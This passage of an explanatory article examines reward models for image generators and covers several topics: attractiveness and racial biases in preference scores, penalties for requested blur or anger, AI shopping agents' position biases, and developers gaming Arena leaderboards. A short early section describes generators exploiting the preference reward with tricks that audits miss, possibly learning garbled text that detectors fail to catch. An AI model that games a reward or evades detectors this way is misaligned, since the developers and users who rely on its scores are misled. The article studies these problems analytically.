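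|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with a bonus for passing the detectors | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| The same, with the veto instead of the bonus | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the generators trained with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto did far better than the bonus, but no better than leaving the detectors out. The generator trained with the veto did win different comparisons. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, against 3% without the veto, and it lost on some prompts where the generator trained without the detectors had won. The researchers then averaged the weights of these two generators, and the resulting generator beat both. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

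A veto also works only against exploits that someone has already noticed. If the generator had a third trick that the audit missed, the preference reward would keep reinforcing it. The generator could even learn to write garbled text that the detector misses. Ban and colleagues' method therefore depends on people examining the results and updating the detectors as new exploits appear.

More votes did help when the researchers trained with both checklists as safeguards but no veto. The win rate was 53.7% with a reward model built on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

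### The test with human voters

Visitors to the Arena leaderboard also compared the generators without knowing which was which. The original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1133, the version trained with both checklists 1190, and the final, averaged version 1202. With a 69-point lead, the final version should win about 60% of its comparisons with the original.

These votes are the study's best evidence that the images improved, because people cast them. But most of the gain came before the researchers added the detectors. That last step added only 12 points, and the final rating has a margin of error of 13 points either way, so we can't tell from the votes whether the veto contributed anything. For Ideogram 4, training with the checklists and a reward for correct lettering raised the rating from 1204 to about 1224.

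The researchers reported live ratings only for the improved versions, so the finding that preference-only training achieves so little depends on judgments by Gemini and GPT-5.4. Human voters might have liked the preference-only images more. For instance, they might penalise a missing object less than Gemini does if the picture is beautiful.

Arena's visitors supplied the prompts and votes used in training, and then judged the results. This is a reasonable way to test whether a generator has learned to please them, but it gives Arena's own researchers an advantage over other developers, and some of the gain may not carry over to other users. The final version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original 60% of the time on 791 prompts from a separate benchmark, compared with 66% on Arena's prompts, though Gemini was the judge in both cases.

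## Which looks are rewarded when images compete

Visitors to the Arena leaderboard preferred the retrained FLUX.2-dev to the original, but their votes don't record why. Someone might choose a portrait because it matches the prompt, or just because the person in it is good-looking. A reward model trained on such votes combines all these reasons into a single score.

### Four qualities in one score

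Suppose a user asks an image generator for a grainy photo of a tired old fisherman. An "aesthetic score" for the result can combine four qualities.

| Quality | What it means for this photo |
|---|---|
| Technical fidelity | The hands and the net have no distortions |
| Fit to the request | The photo is grainy, and the fisherman looks old and tired |
| Average taste | Most people like the light, colours and composition |
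| Attractiveness of the subject | The fisherman is good-looking |

A sharp, sunlit portrait of a handsome young fisherman would do well on everything except how closely it matches the request. If the score gives that match too little weight, the portrait will beat the photo the user asked for.

Developers' instructions to human raters often mix these qualities too. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares the instructions behind several preference models. For PickScore, people simply clicked on the image they preferred. The instructions for HPS mention personal aesthetic appeal, image quality and the match with the text. Those for ImageReward cover the match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, and put the least emphasis on taste.

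Some developers score these qualities separately. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) gives an image no reward unless it matches the prompt closely enough. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes separate rewards for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits. The portrait reward checks for errors such as the wrong number of fingers, but it is also designed to favour attractive faces. The generator's arena rating rose by 78 points after the full training, but the report doesn't say how much of that gain came from better-looking people.

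Taste may also count for more as generators improve. Xu and colleagues had their raters compare images first on how well they matched the prompt, then on distortions, then on texture, and last on aesthetic appeal. Images from good generators usually pass the first two checks, so raters choose between them on texture and appeal.

### A ranking of faces

*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) defines the attractiveness halo effect as the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good traits. Mannering and colleagues tested whether people also judge pictures of attractive people to be of better quality. They analysed responses from 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from the public CelebA-HQ collection. One group ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic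 preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main analysis leaves out the AI-generated faces and compares the two real photographs in each set, which should have about the same technical fidelity. In both groups, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). The effect was stronger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity seems to reduce the bias without removing it. Faces that people found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no clear difference.

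People rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. Good lighting could also make both the photograph and the person in it look better. None of the real photographs were labelled "blurry" in the collection, which rules out blur but not other differences in quality.

### The simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two entrants, real photographs and AI-generated faces. In one version, they used less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) and more attractive AI faces (67.9). In the other, the real faces were more attractive (63.5, against 53.7 for the AI faces). Both entrants started at 1500, and the researchers replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times.

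| Instruction | Less attractive real faces | More attractive AI faces | More attractive real faces | Less attractive AI faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 1441 | 1559 | 1499 | 1501 |
| Aesthetic preference | 1434 | 1566 | 1512 | 1488 |
| Both groups together | 1438 | 1562 | 1506 | 1494 |

The attractive AI faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The attractive real faces finished only 12 points ahead, or about 52%, but the gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first case. When the researchers varied the gap, the ratings generally moved with it.

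The real faces didn't win under the fidelity instruction even when they were more attractive, so participants can't have seen them as much better made than the AI faces. The simulation is therefore good evidence that attractiveness can decide a contest between images of similar visible quality, but it doesn't show that people would overlook an obvious flaw. Mannering and colleagues present it as a constructed case that reveals a vulnerability, and don't claim to have measured the distortion in any real leaderboard.

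### Forty edits to a face

To test whether reward models have the same bias, Mannering and colleagues used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 face images. Four edits per attribute for each face produced 16,000 images. They scored every image with the reward models and calculated the correlation between the scores and the strength of each edit, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

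| Score | Strongest correlation | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive (0.68) | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | Attractive (0.64) | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | Attractive (0.52) | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | Attractive (0.49) | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | Wearing a necklace (−0.34) |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Pointy nose (0.35) |
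| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Bushy eyebrows (0.33) |

The first five learned from human preferences between images. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of them and the fourth strongest for ImageReward, at 0.30. When a detailed caption for each image replaced "a photo of a face", the correlation with attractiveness generally fell, but it disappeared only for ImageReward. That fits the finding that instructions matter, although ImageReward's raters also wrote descriptions and gave separate quality ratings before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully.

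The editing model may have changed more than the intended attribute, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five that had real photographs in its training data. In two collections with attractiveness labels, the correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in scores, a modest share that could still matter a great deal once a generator is trained on the score.

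In one comparison, the bias towards attractive faces outweighed visible flaws. The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, to make an attractive face, and GPT-Image-2, from 2026, to make an unattractive one with the same structure. The attractive face had misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and over-smoothed skin, but all four preference models still scored it higher. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

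### Requests for an unattractive face

A reward model can also steer a generator while it makes a single image. Many generators start from random noise, and a method called ReNO adjusts that noise step by step to raise the reward, without changing the generator or the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They scored the faces with a model that predicts attractiveness from 0 to 1.

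Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps with the generator PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. The PixArt-α images stopped showing what the prompt asked for, but their HPSv2.1 score, which is supposed to take the prompt into account, rose from 0.284 to 0.348. In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, according to a classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

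The researchers also tried to correct the scores. If S is an image's score and A its predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

S + β₀A + β₁

The two constants are chosen so that the corrected score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. A negative β₀ lowers the scores of attractive faces. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four preference models and five generators, correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to between −0.01 and 0.11.

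This takes little effort and seems to work as a score correction, but it may not make the scores better measures of quality. A badly distorted face is usually unattractive too, so the correction could restore some points the image deserved to lose. The researchers didn't report training a generator on the corrected scores, which would be a harder test. They consider better instructions a more lasting fix because these reduce the bias before it enters the data. They also suggest rating different qualities separately. People who spent longer on the survey showed less bias, but that could be chance.

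### What happens to the people depicted

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same noise-adjusting method to test what else changes when images are optimised for a higher reward. Their first experiment used prompts that specified a person's gender, often with a race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or holding a book. A classifier checked images from three generators for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content before and after 100 steps of optimisation.

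Optimising against PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible person that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Classifiers that flag unsuitable images can be biased against certain bodies, but the skin measure doesn't depend on a judgment of what is unsuitable, and the example images show people losing their clothes.

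The second experiment tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race or gender. The prompts named only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Such prompts tend to produce a narrow range of people, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would give, for example, a Black female doctor. They did this for combinations of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, then optimised the images.

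Optimising images against HPS made 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at the start look White by the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who already looked White nearly always stayed that way. Optimising against ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

When the researchers ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score, people who didn't look White generally stayed that way, so the direction of the reward matters. If the search had only found unusual noise that almost any change would undo, lowering the score should also have returned the generator to its usual White doctor. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers assigned race and gender by using CLIP to compare each image with photographs of people who had reported their own. HPS is a retrained version of CLIP, so optimising against it might shift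 CLIP's classification more than the visible face.

Scores for ready-made images support the same conclusion. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested HPS and ImageReward on sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. On average, the models ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest". If White faces get higher scores whatever the prompt, optimisation will tend to produce them. For occupations, the scores also followed American employment figures, with men scoring higher in jobs held mostly by men.

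The two studies found opposite shifts in gender. Optimising for HPSv2.1 made portraits more feminine in Mannering and colleagues' tests, while optimising for ImageReward in the other study turned many female workers into men. The studies used different reward models and prompts, so neither result is likely to hold for all reward models. Both studies found a shift towards White faces. When Mannering and colleagues trained a face generator against PickScore, it often made non-White faces White.

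### Penalties for blur, grain and anger

Photographers sometimes want grain, blur or harsh light. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to images that follow requests for such qualities. They used a VLM to rewrite 300 image descriptions to include qualities that developers usually treat as faults, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Image generators then made one picture from each original description and one from its rewritten version. The researchers used a VLM, whose judgments agreed well with people's, to choose the picture that better fitted the rewritten description. They then checked how often each reward model gave that picture the higher score.

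| Model | Gave the better-fitting picture the higher score |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which match images with text and have no training on human preferences, did best, so the requests can't have been too hard to understand. HPSv3 did worse than chance. For one request for a noisy, badly lit picture, it gave the clean image 11.56 and the picture that followed the request 0.17. PickScore did fairly well despite its strong bias towards attractive faces, so a model can have that bias without heavily penalising blur.

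Guo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,928 real photographs in which blur, grain or extreme exposure appeared to be deliberate. For each one, they generated an image with the same content but without the effect. HPSv3 scored the generated image 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect. For photographs imitating degraded film, the gap was 13.2. Some of these gaps could reflect other differences between real photographs and AI images. Real paintings also scored low, averaging 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23.

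HPSv3 also tended to score unhappy faces lower than happy ones, even when the prompt asked for unhappiness. The researchers generated pictures of happy people and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. HPSv3's figures were 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. Similarly, a version of FLUX trained partly on HPSv2.1 followed requests for happy faces but often produced neutral or even cheerful people when the prompt asked for a negative emotion.

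### The dispute over a universal taste

Guo and colleagues argue that developers are imposing the taste of an imaginary average person on everyone. They point out that nearly 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40, and that it was trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Discarding the disputed pairs removes most of the evidence that tastes differ. They also worry about "reversed alignment", in which users come to accept the model's taste as correct.

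The looks that are rewarded may reflect the taste of particular groups rather than average taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used both to select training images and to score the images that models generate. The predictor learned partly from the votes of photographers on an English-language website and partly from ratings by AI enthusiasts, and its creator made some design choices based on personal taste. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, and none of those came from the departments of African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian art.

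Those departments hold many three-dimensional objects, and the predictor also gave low scores to European sculpture, so part of the gap arises because it scores flat pictures higher. But its scores also differ greatly among paintings. In another collection, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, reached the threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. Among web images, those with captions that mentioned women reached the threshold more often than chance would predict, and those with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people reached it less often.

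Guo and colleagues respond to the opposing view that a default should please most people. On this view, the models reflect what the majority likes, and anyone with a different taste can ask for something else.

Mannering and colleagues' participants favoured attractive faces, so a model that favours them reflects a real preference. But optimisation can go beyond what people like. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote image prompts to raise the score from one of two general models, HPSv3 or Q-Align. Viewers who compared the results preferred the images from the original prompts, which were rated 1016, against 959 for the HPSv3 images and 922 for the Q-Align images.

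Whether users can get a different look by asking for it depends on the generator. PixArt-α, steered by HPSv2.1, did not produce an unattractive face when asked for one. The version of FLUX that had trouble depicting anger also often failed to produce unpolished styles. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten request showed the requested qualities no better than its ordinary picture did. However, training a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore did not significantly change how often it succeeded. Guo and colleagues also found that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can produce both polished and deliberately unpolished images, and GPT-Image-2 made the unattractive face that Mannering and colleagues asked for.

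A generator can therefore have a pleasing default look and still follow requests, and users of the better commercial generators can get a different look by asking for it. The reply fails for generators optimised heavily for a score that ignores the request. It also assumes that users know what to ask for. Someone who wants a picture of a doctor won't see that optimisation turned a Black woman into a White man, and nobody should have to specify that a woman holding a book is clothed.

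### Scores for individual tastes

Personalised scoring would rate images by the individual user's preferences instead of an average person's. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes a model that infers from a user's past choices which criteria matter to that user, then scores new images by them. Two users can then disagree about the same pair of images without either choice counting as an error.

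Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,000 AI-generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Their personalised model predicted which of two images a new user would rate higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. On pairs where users disagreed, a single score for everyone could be right at most 50% of the time. The personalised model was right on 61.4% of these pairs for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55.2% for new users, so it still misses much of what makes one person's taste different.

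The images it helped to produce were more popular than those optimised with general scores. In the viewing study, which covered six people's tastes, the original images were rated 1016, images optimised for someone else's taste 1038, and images optimised for the viewer's own taste 1065. Nearly half of the gain therefore did not depend on matching the viewer's taste. The remaining 27 points mean that people would choose the image made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time.

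Optimising for a personal score can still override the user's request. One of Maerten and colleagues' prompts was for giant mossy rocks floating in a sea of clouds, "inspired by surrealist art". Optimising with the personalised model moved the picture away from stylised digital art and towards realistic textures and lighting. The user may like realistic pictures in general, but this request was for surrealism. The score could also learn a user's preference for young or White faces and apply it to every doctor the user requests. A separate check that the picture matches the request, like the one in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, could keep the rocks surrealist, but it wouldn't correct the bias in the doctors' faces, because the prompt doesn't specify how they should look.

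## What happens to rankings when entrants optimise their images

Most experiments so far edited some pictures and left the competing ones unchanged. On a real booking site or leaderboard, other entrants can edit their pictures too, and a picture that beats unedited ones may lose its lead once they do.

### A market with ten hotels

Suppose ten hotels offer equally good rooms with equally good photos. Under Luce's rule, each gets 10% of the bookings. One hotel then edits its photo and raises its utility by 1, slightly less than the 1.2 units that CVPO's images gained with Cherep and colleagues' nine models. Its worth is now 2.72, against 1 for each rival, so its share is

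2.72 / (2.72 + 9) ≈ 23%

and each of the others falls to about 8.5%. If all ten hotels edit their photos equally well, every worth is 2.72 and each hotel is back at 10%, minus what it spent on editing.

If nine of the ten hotels have edited their photos, the tenth's share of bookings is 1 / (1 + 9 × 2.72), or 3.9%. Suppose the bookings earn the ten hotels a total profit of $10,000 a month. Editing is then worth about $1,320 a month to the first hotel that does it and $610 to the last. If editing costs $300, every hotel does better by editing, whatever the others do, and all ten end up $300 poorer than if none had edited. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because no hotel can gain by changing only its own decision. If editing costs $1,000, only three hotels will do it, because it would earn a fourth only $950.

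A site that sorts hotels into a strict order can make the waste worse. Suppose two hotels compete for first place, which is worth $2,000 more than second and goes to whichever spends more on its photo. Neither can settle on a fixed amount below $2,000, because the other could beat it by spending a dollar more. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between zero and $2,000. Together they spend $2,000 on average, which is all the extra value of first place.

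These examples assume that the number of bookings is fixed. Better photos might persuade more people to travel, which would benefit every hotel. They might also make people distrust all the photos, as may have happened with AI-generated dish pictures on Zomato. AI editing is cheap, so hotels may waste little money on it. Travellers could lose more than hotels do if every room is edited to glow in evening light and no photo shows what the room is really like.

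### When editing carries information

Editing can help travellers if it costs less for hotels with better rooms. Suppose five of the ten hotels have better rooms, but travellers can't tell this from the original photos. The better hotels can get an attractive photo for $300 a month by opening the curtains and hiring a photographer. The other five would have to redecorate first, which would bring their cost to $1,500. An attractive photo is never worth that much to them, so only the better hotels get one. Together they receive 73% of the bookings instead of 50%, so more travellers stay in better rooms. Michael Spence described this mechanism, called signalling, in a 1973 model of education and hiring.

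An AI image editor can add a fake sea view as cheaply as it can brighten a real one. Once the worse hotels edit their photos too, travellers learn nothing about the room from an attractive photo. Disclosure rules and fines can restore some of that information if they make false edits more expensive than accurate ones.

Now suppose all ten hotels have equally good rooms, but only five have access to a good editor. Those five also end up with 73% of the bookings, although no traveller gets a better room. A booking site that looked only at bookings couldn't tell the two cases apart. Guests' reviews would be more useful, since they should favour the five popular hotels only if their rooms are better.

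### Rules that allow for editing

The booking site can also anticipate the edits when it designs its ranking. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, according to *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024). The entrants in this problem only want a good result for themselves, unlike the opponents assumed in earlier research, who want to mislead the system.

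The decision maker first announces a rule, f, that accepts or rejects each entrant. An entrant with features x can change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the standard model, in which the entrant weighs the result against the cost. In its usual form, the entrant chooses x′ to

maximise f(x′) − λc(x, x′)

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and λ sets how much the cost matters. The decision maker looks for the rule that will be most accurate after the entrants have responded to it.

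A booking site might feature hotels whose photos score at least 6 out of 10 for natural light. If being featured is worth $200 and each extra point costs $100, hotels with true scores from 4 up to 6 will edit their photos to reach 6. The site can respond by raising the threshold to 8, which only hotels with a true score of at least 6 can afford to reach. It then features the hotels it originally wanted, but those with true scores between 6 and 8 have to pay for edits that exaggerate their light.

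This correction works only if the site knows what an edit costs and the cost is similar for everyone. If software can raise any photo to 10 for a few cents, no threshold will separate bright rooms from dark ones. The site would then need evidence that is harder to fake, such as an unedited photo or a guest's review.

In this example, one hotel's edit does not hurt another, but only one hotel can be first in a ranking. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) study entrants whose changes affect one another. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the entrants' responses have a single equilibrium that a computer can find efficiently. They also show that a decision maker can learn a rule that works well at that equilibrium. A booking site using this approach would design its ranking rule for the photos that hotels will submit once they know the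 rule. Those photos may look very different from its current ones.

### What shopping agents buy

The ten hotels all faced the same buyers, whose preferences were known. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tests what AI buyers respond to, using a mock online shop called ACES. A VLM sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, with their pictures, titles, prices and ratings. Its instructions are to choose a good product for a typical person, explain the choice and add the product to the basket. The shop uses real Amazon listings in eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. The main results cover three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

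The researchers ran each category 1,000 times, shuffling the products' positions. The models often concentrated their purchases on a few products, which sometimes differed from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. Human shoppers with varied needs would probably spread their purchases more widely, but the agents had no information about any particular shopper. If many people give the same agent an equally vague request, a seller can gain a lot by learning what that model tends to choose.

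Position had a large effect. In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues also randomised the prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then fitted a conditional logit to the choices. The table shows what their estimates imply for eight identical products, each of which would be chosen 12.5% of the time if position didn't matter.

| Model | Best position | Share there | Worst position | Share there |
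|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each preferred a different column, so no single position is best for every agent. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its utility for Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.2 units, about as much as optimising images did in Cherep and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the models in those experiments chose from pictures alone. Claude Sonnet 4 would also have paid about twice as much for the same product in the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect.

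The shop's labels also affected how often a product sold. If a product would otherwise sell 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised its chance of selling to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

The models sometimes failed to choose a product with a small but real advantage. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. In some failures, a model identified the better price or rating but treated it as a display error. A seller who slightly improves a product therefore can't count on these models to choose it.

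### One reworded title

Allouah and colleagues also tested what happens when a seller uses AI to appeal to these buyers. They picked one product in each category, gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and every competitor's sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing features. For a desk mat, GPT-4.1 moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer to the front. The researchers ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one, using the same arrangements of products.

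On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in three quarters of the combinations of product and model, the new title made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the gain was between 9 and 24 points.

The pictures stayed the same, so this result concerns text. It shows that a seller can win sales from AI agents by changing only how a listing presents a product. It doesn't show how much a better photo would add when the agent can also read the title, price and rating. Some of the new titles may also have given the agent useful information, just as putting "waterproof" early in a title helps a shopper who needs a waterproof mat.

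In a small test in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a VLM rank lists of ten products by their images and descriptions. As a baseline, they used commercial AI tools to add to one product's description and edit its picture, without feedback from the ranking model. The product rose by a modest 0.3 places on average. The ranking model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was small, and an editing loop with feedback might do better.

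In both studies, only one seller changed its listing at a time. Allouah and colleagues point out that the effects could grow or shrink if several sellers did the same. Under Luce's rule, equal gains for all sellers would cancel out. Sellers might also have to optimise their listings again whenever a developer updates a model. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

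### Whether agents see the pictures

How much these effects matter depends on how many purchases AI agents make. Allouah and colleagues note that OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and that 75% of retailers in a Salesforce survey said AI agents would be essential by 2026. This evidence shows what companies expected, but a seller deciding how much to spend on agents would need to know the agents' share of actual sales.

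A photo can influence an agent directly only if the agent sees it. An agent that uses a web browser, as in ACES, may take a screenshot of the page, but others read product data straight from the shop, and that data may not include images. When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a ranked list without images, position and badges still had strong effects. A photo could help indirectly in this case if it attracted human buyers whose reviews later appeared in the data.

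### How blind votes become a ranking

Image generators compete for ratings as well as sales. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all its visitors' blind votes, so a win against a strong generator counts for more than a win against a weak one. It reports the results on an Elo-like scale, where a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of contests.

On June 3, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 66 image generators with about 5.4 million votes in total. The leader, from OpenAI, was 104 points ahead of the next generator and should have beaten it about 65% of the time. The generators behind it were much closer together. The second led the eighth by 48 points, which corresponds to a 57% chance of winning, and a gain of 69 points would have moved the ninth to third.

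The ranking also depends on what visitors ask for. Arena reports that about 43% of prompts request photorealistic or cinematic images, and it publishes separate rankings for seven categories. In January 2026, the generator Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits, so its overall rank would probably rise if visitors asked for more portraits. In February, Arena began excluding unsuitable prompts, such as requests for a video or a text-only CV. Removing these prompts, about 15% of the total, raised the scores of the stronger generators and lowered those of the weaker ones. Arena says votes on such prompts had obscured the differences between generators.

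According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Alibaba's AI Arena leaderboard uses more than 200 evaluators from various professions and requires at least 10,000 comparisons before it reports a score. The evaluators consider specific qualities, such as the accuracy of the subject and the style. This makes it harder for a generator to win on general attractiveness alone, but the results represent fewer people.

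Developers use these ratings as targets. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the new generator scored 79 points higher than the company's previous one, and calls it a step in building the company's "hill-climbing machine for image generation". A developer can raise its rating by making images that follow prompts more accurately, or by making the people in them better-looking, which was enough to decide the simulated contest between real and AI-generated faces.

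### The argument over private testing

A developer can also climb a leaderboard by entering several versions and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on Arena's chatbot leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Developers could enter private variants, which are unreleased versions that compete under anonymous labels, and didn't have to publish their scores. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

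Picking the highest score among several variants of a model exaggerates the model's quality, even if the variants are equally good. A rating based on 1,000 votes in evenly matched contests has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would seem about 22 points better than it is. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the exaggeration would fall to about 13 points.

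Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, although their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 variants, so Arena's estimate seems reasonable for the part of the gain that comes from luck. Any further gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, and finding the variant that voters like best is useful.

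The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer with several entries can publish the one with the luckiest rating.

Meta's entry raised a different problem, because voters were rating a version of Llama 4 that most users wouldn't get. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena promised to add the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

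Since then, Arena has changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published under the company's earlier name, promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 Arena began to remove votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had competed anonymously before its release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive, which deals with much of the problem of lucky scores.

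The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address Meta's case. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. A developer also can't stop the testing of a public model once it has begun. As recently as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed developers to choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for public models under test. The current rules no longer mention this option.

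Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' two main proposals, which were to publish every private variant's score and to set a strict limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Developers can still test as many variants as Arena's systems can handle, see the results in private and withdraw the variants they don't like.

### Gaming or improvement

Developers can also use the votes, or the prompts that visitors write, to train their models. People disagree about whether this is gaming the ranking or the kind of improvement the ranking is meant to reward.

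Training a generator on past votes arguably improves it, because the vote is meant to find out which generator people prefer. Visitors write their own prompts and vote blind, so a developer can't win by memorising answers or relying on a famous name. If the training makes new visitors choose the developer's images more often, the developer has given them more of what they want. Arena argues that any sizeable gain in score requires a substantially better model.

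This competition is also less wasteful than the one between the ten hotels. If every generator improved by 69 points, the ranking would stay the same, but users would prefer the new images to the old ones about 60% of the time. Users gain from this because they want the images themselves, whereas the hotels' guests were paying for the rooms and gained nothing when every photo improved.

Visitors to Arena vote by comparing two images, often quickly, and may never use either of them. Training on these votes fits a generator to those visitors and the prompts they write. A publisher who needs accurate diagrams could then choose the top-ranked generator and get one that excels at portraits. As more developers train on the votes, the ranking could become a worse guide for anyone whose needs differ from those of Arena's visitors.

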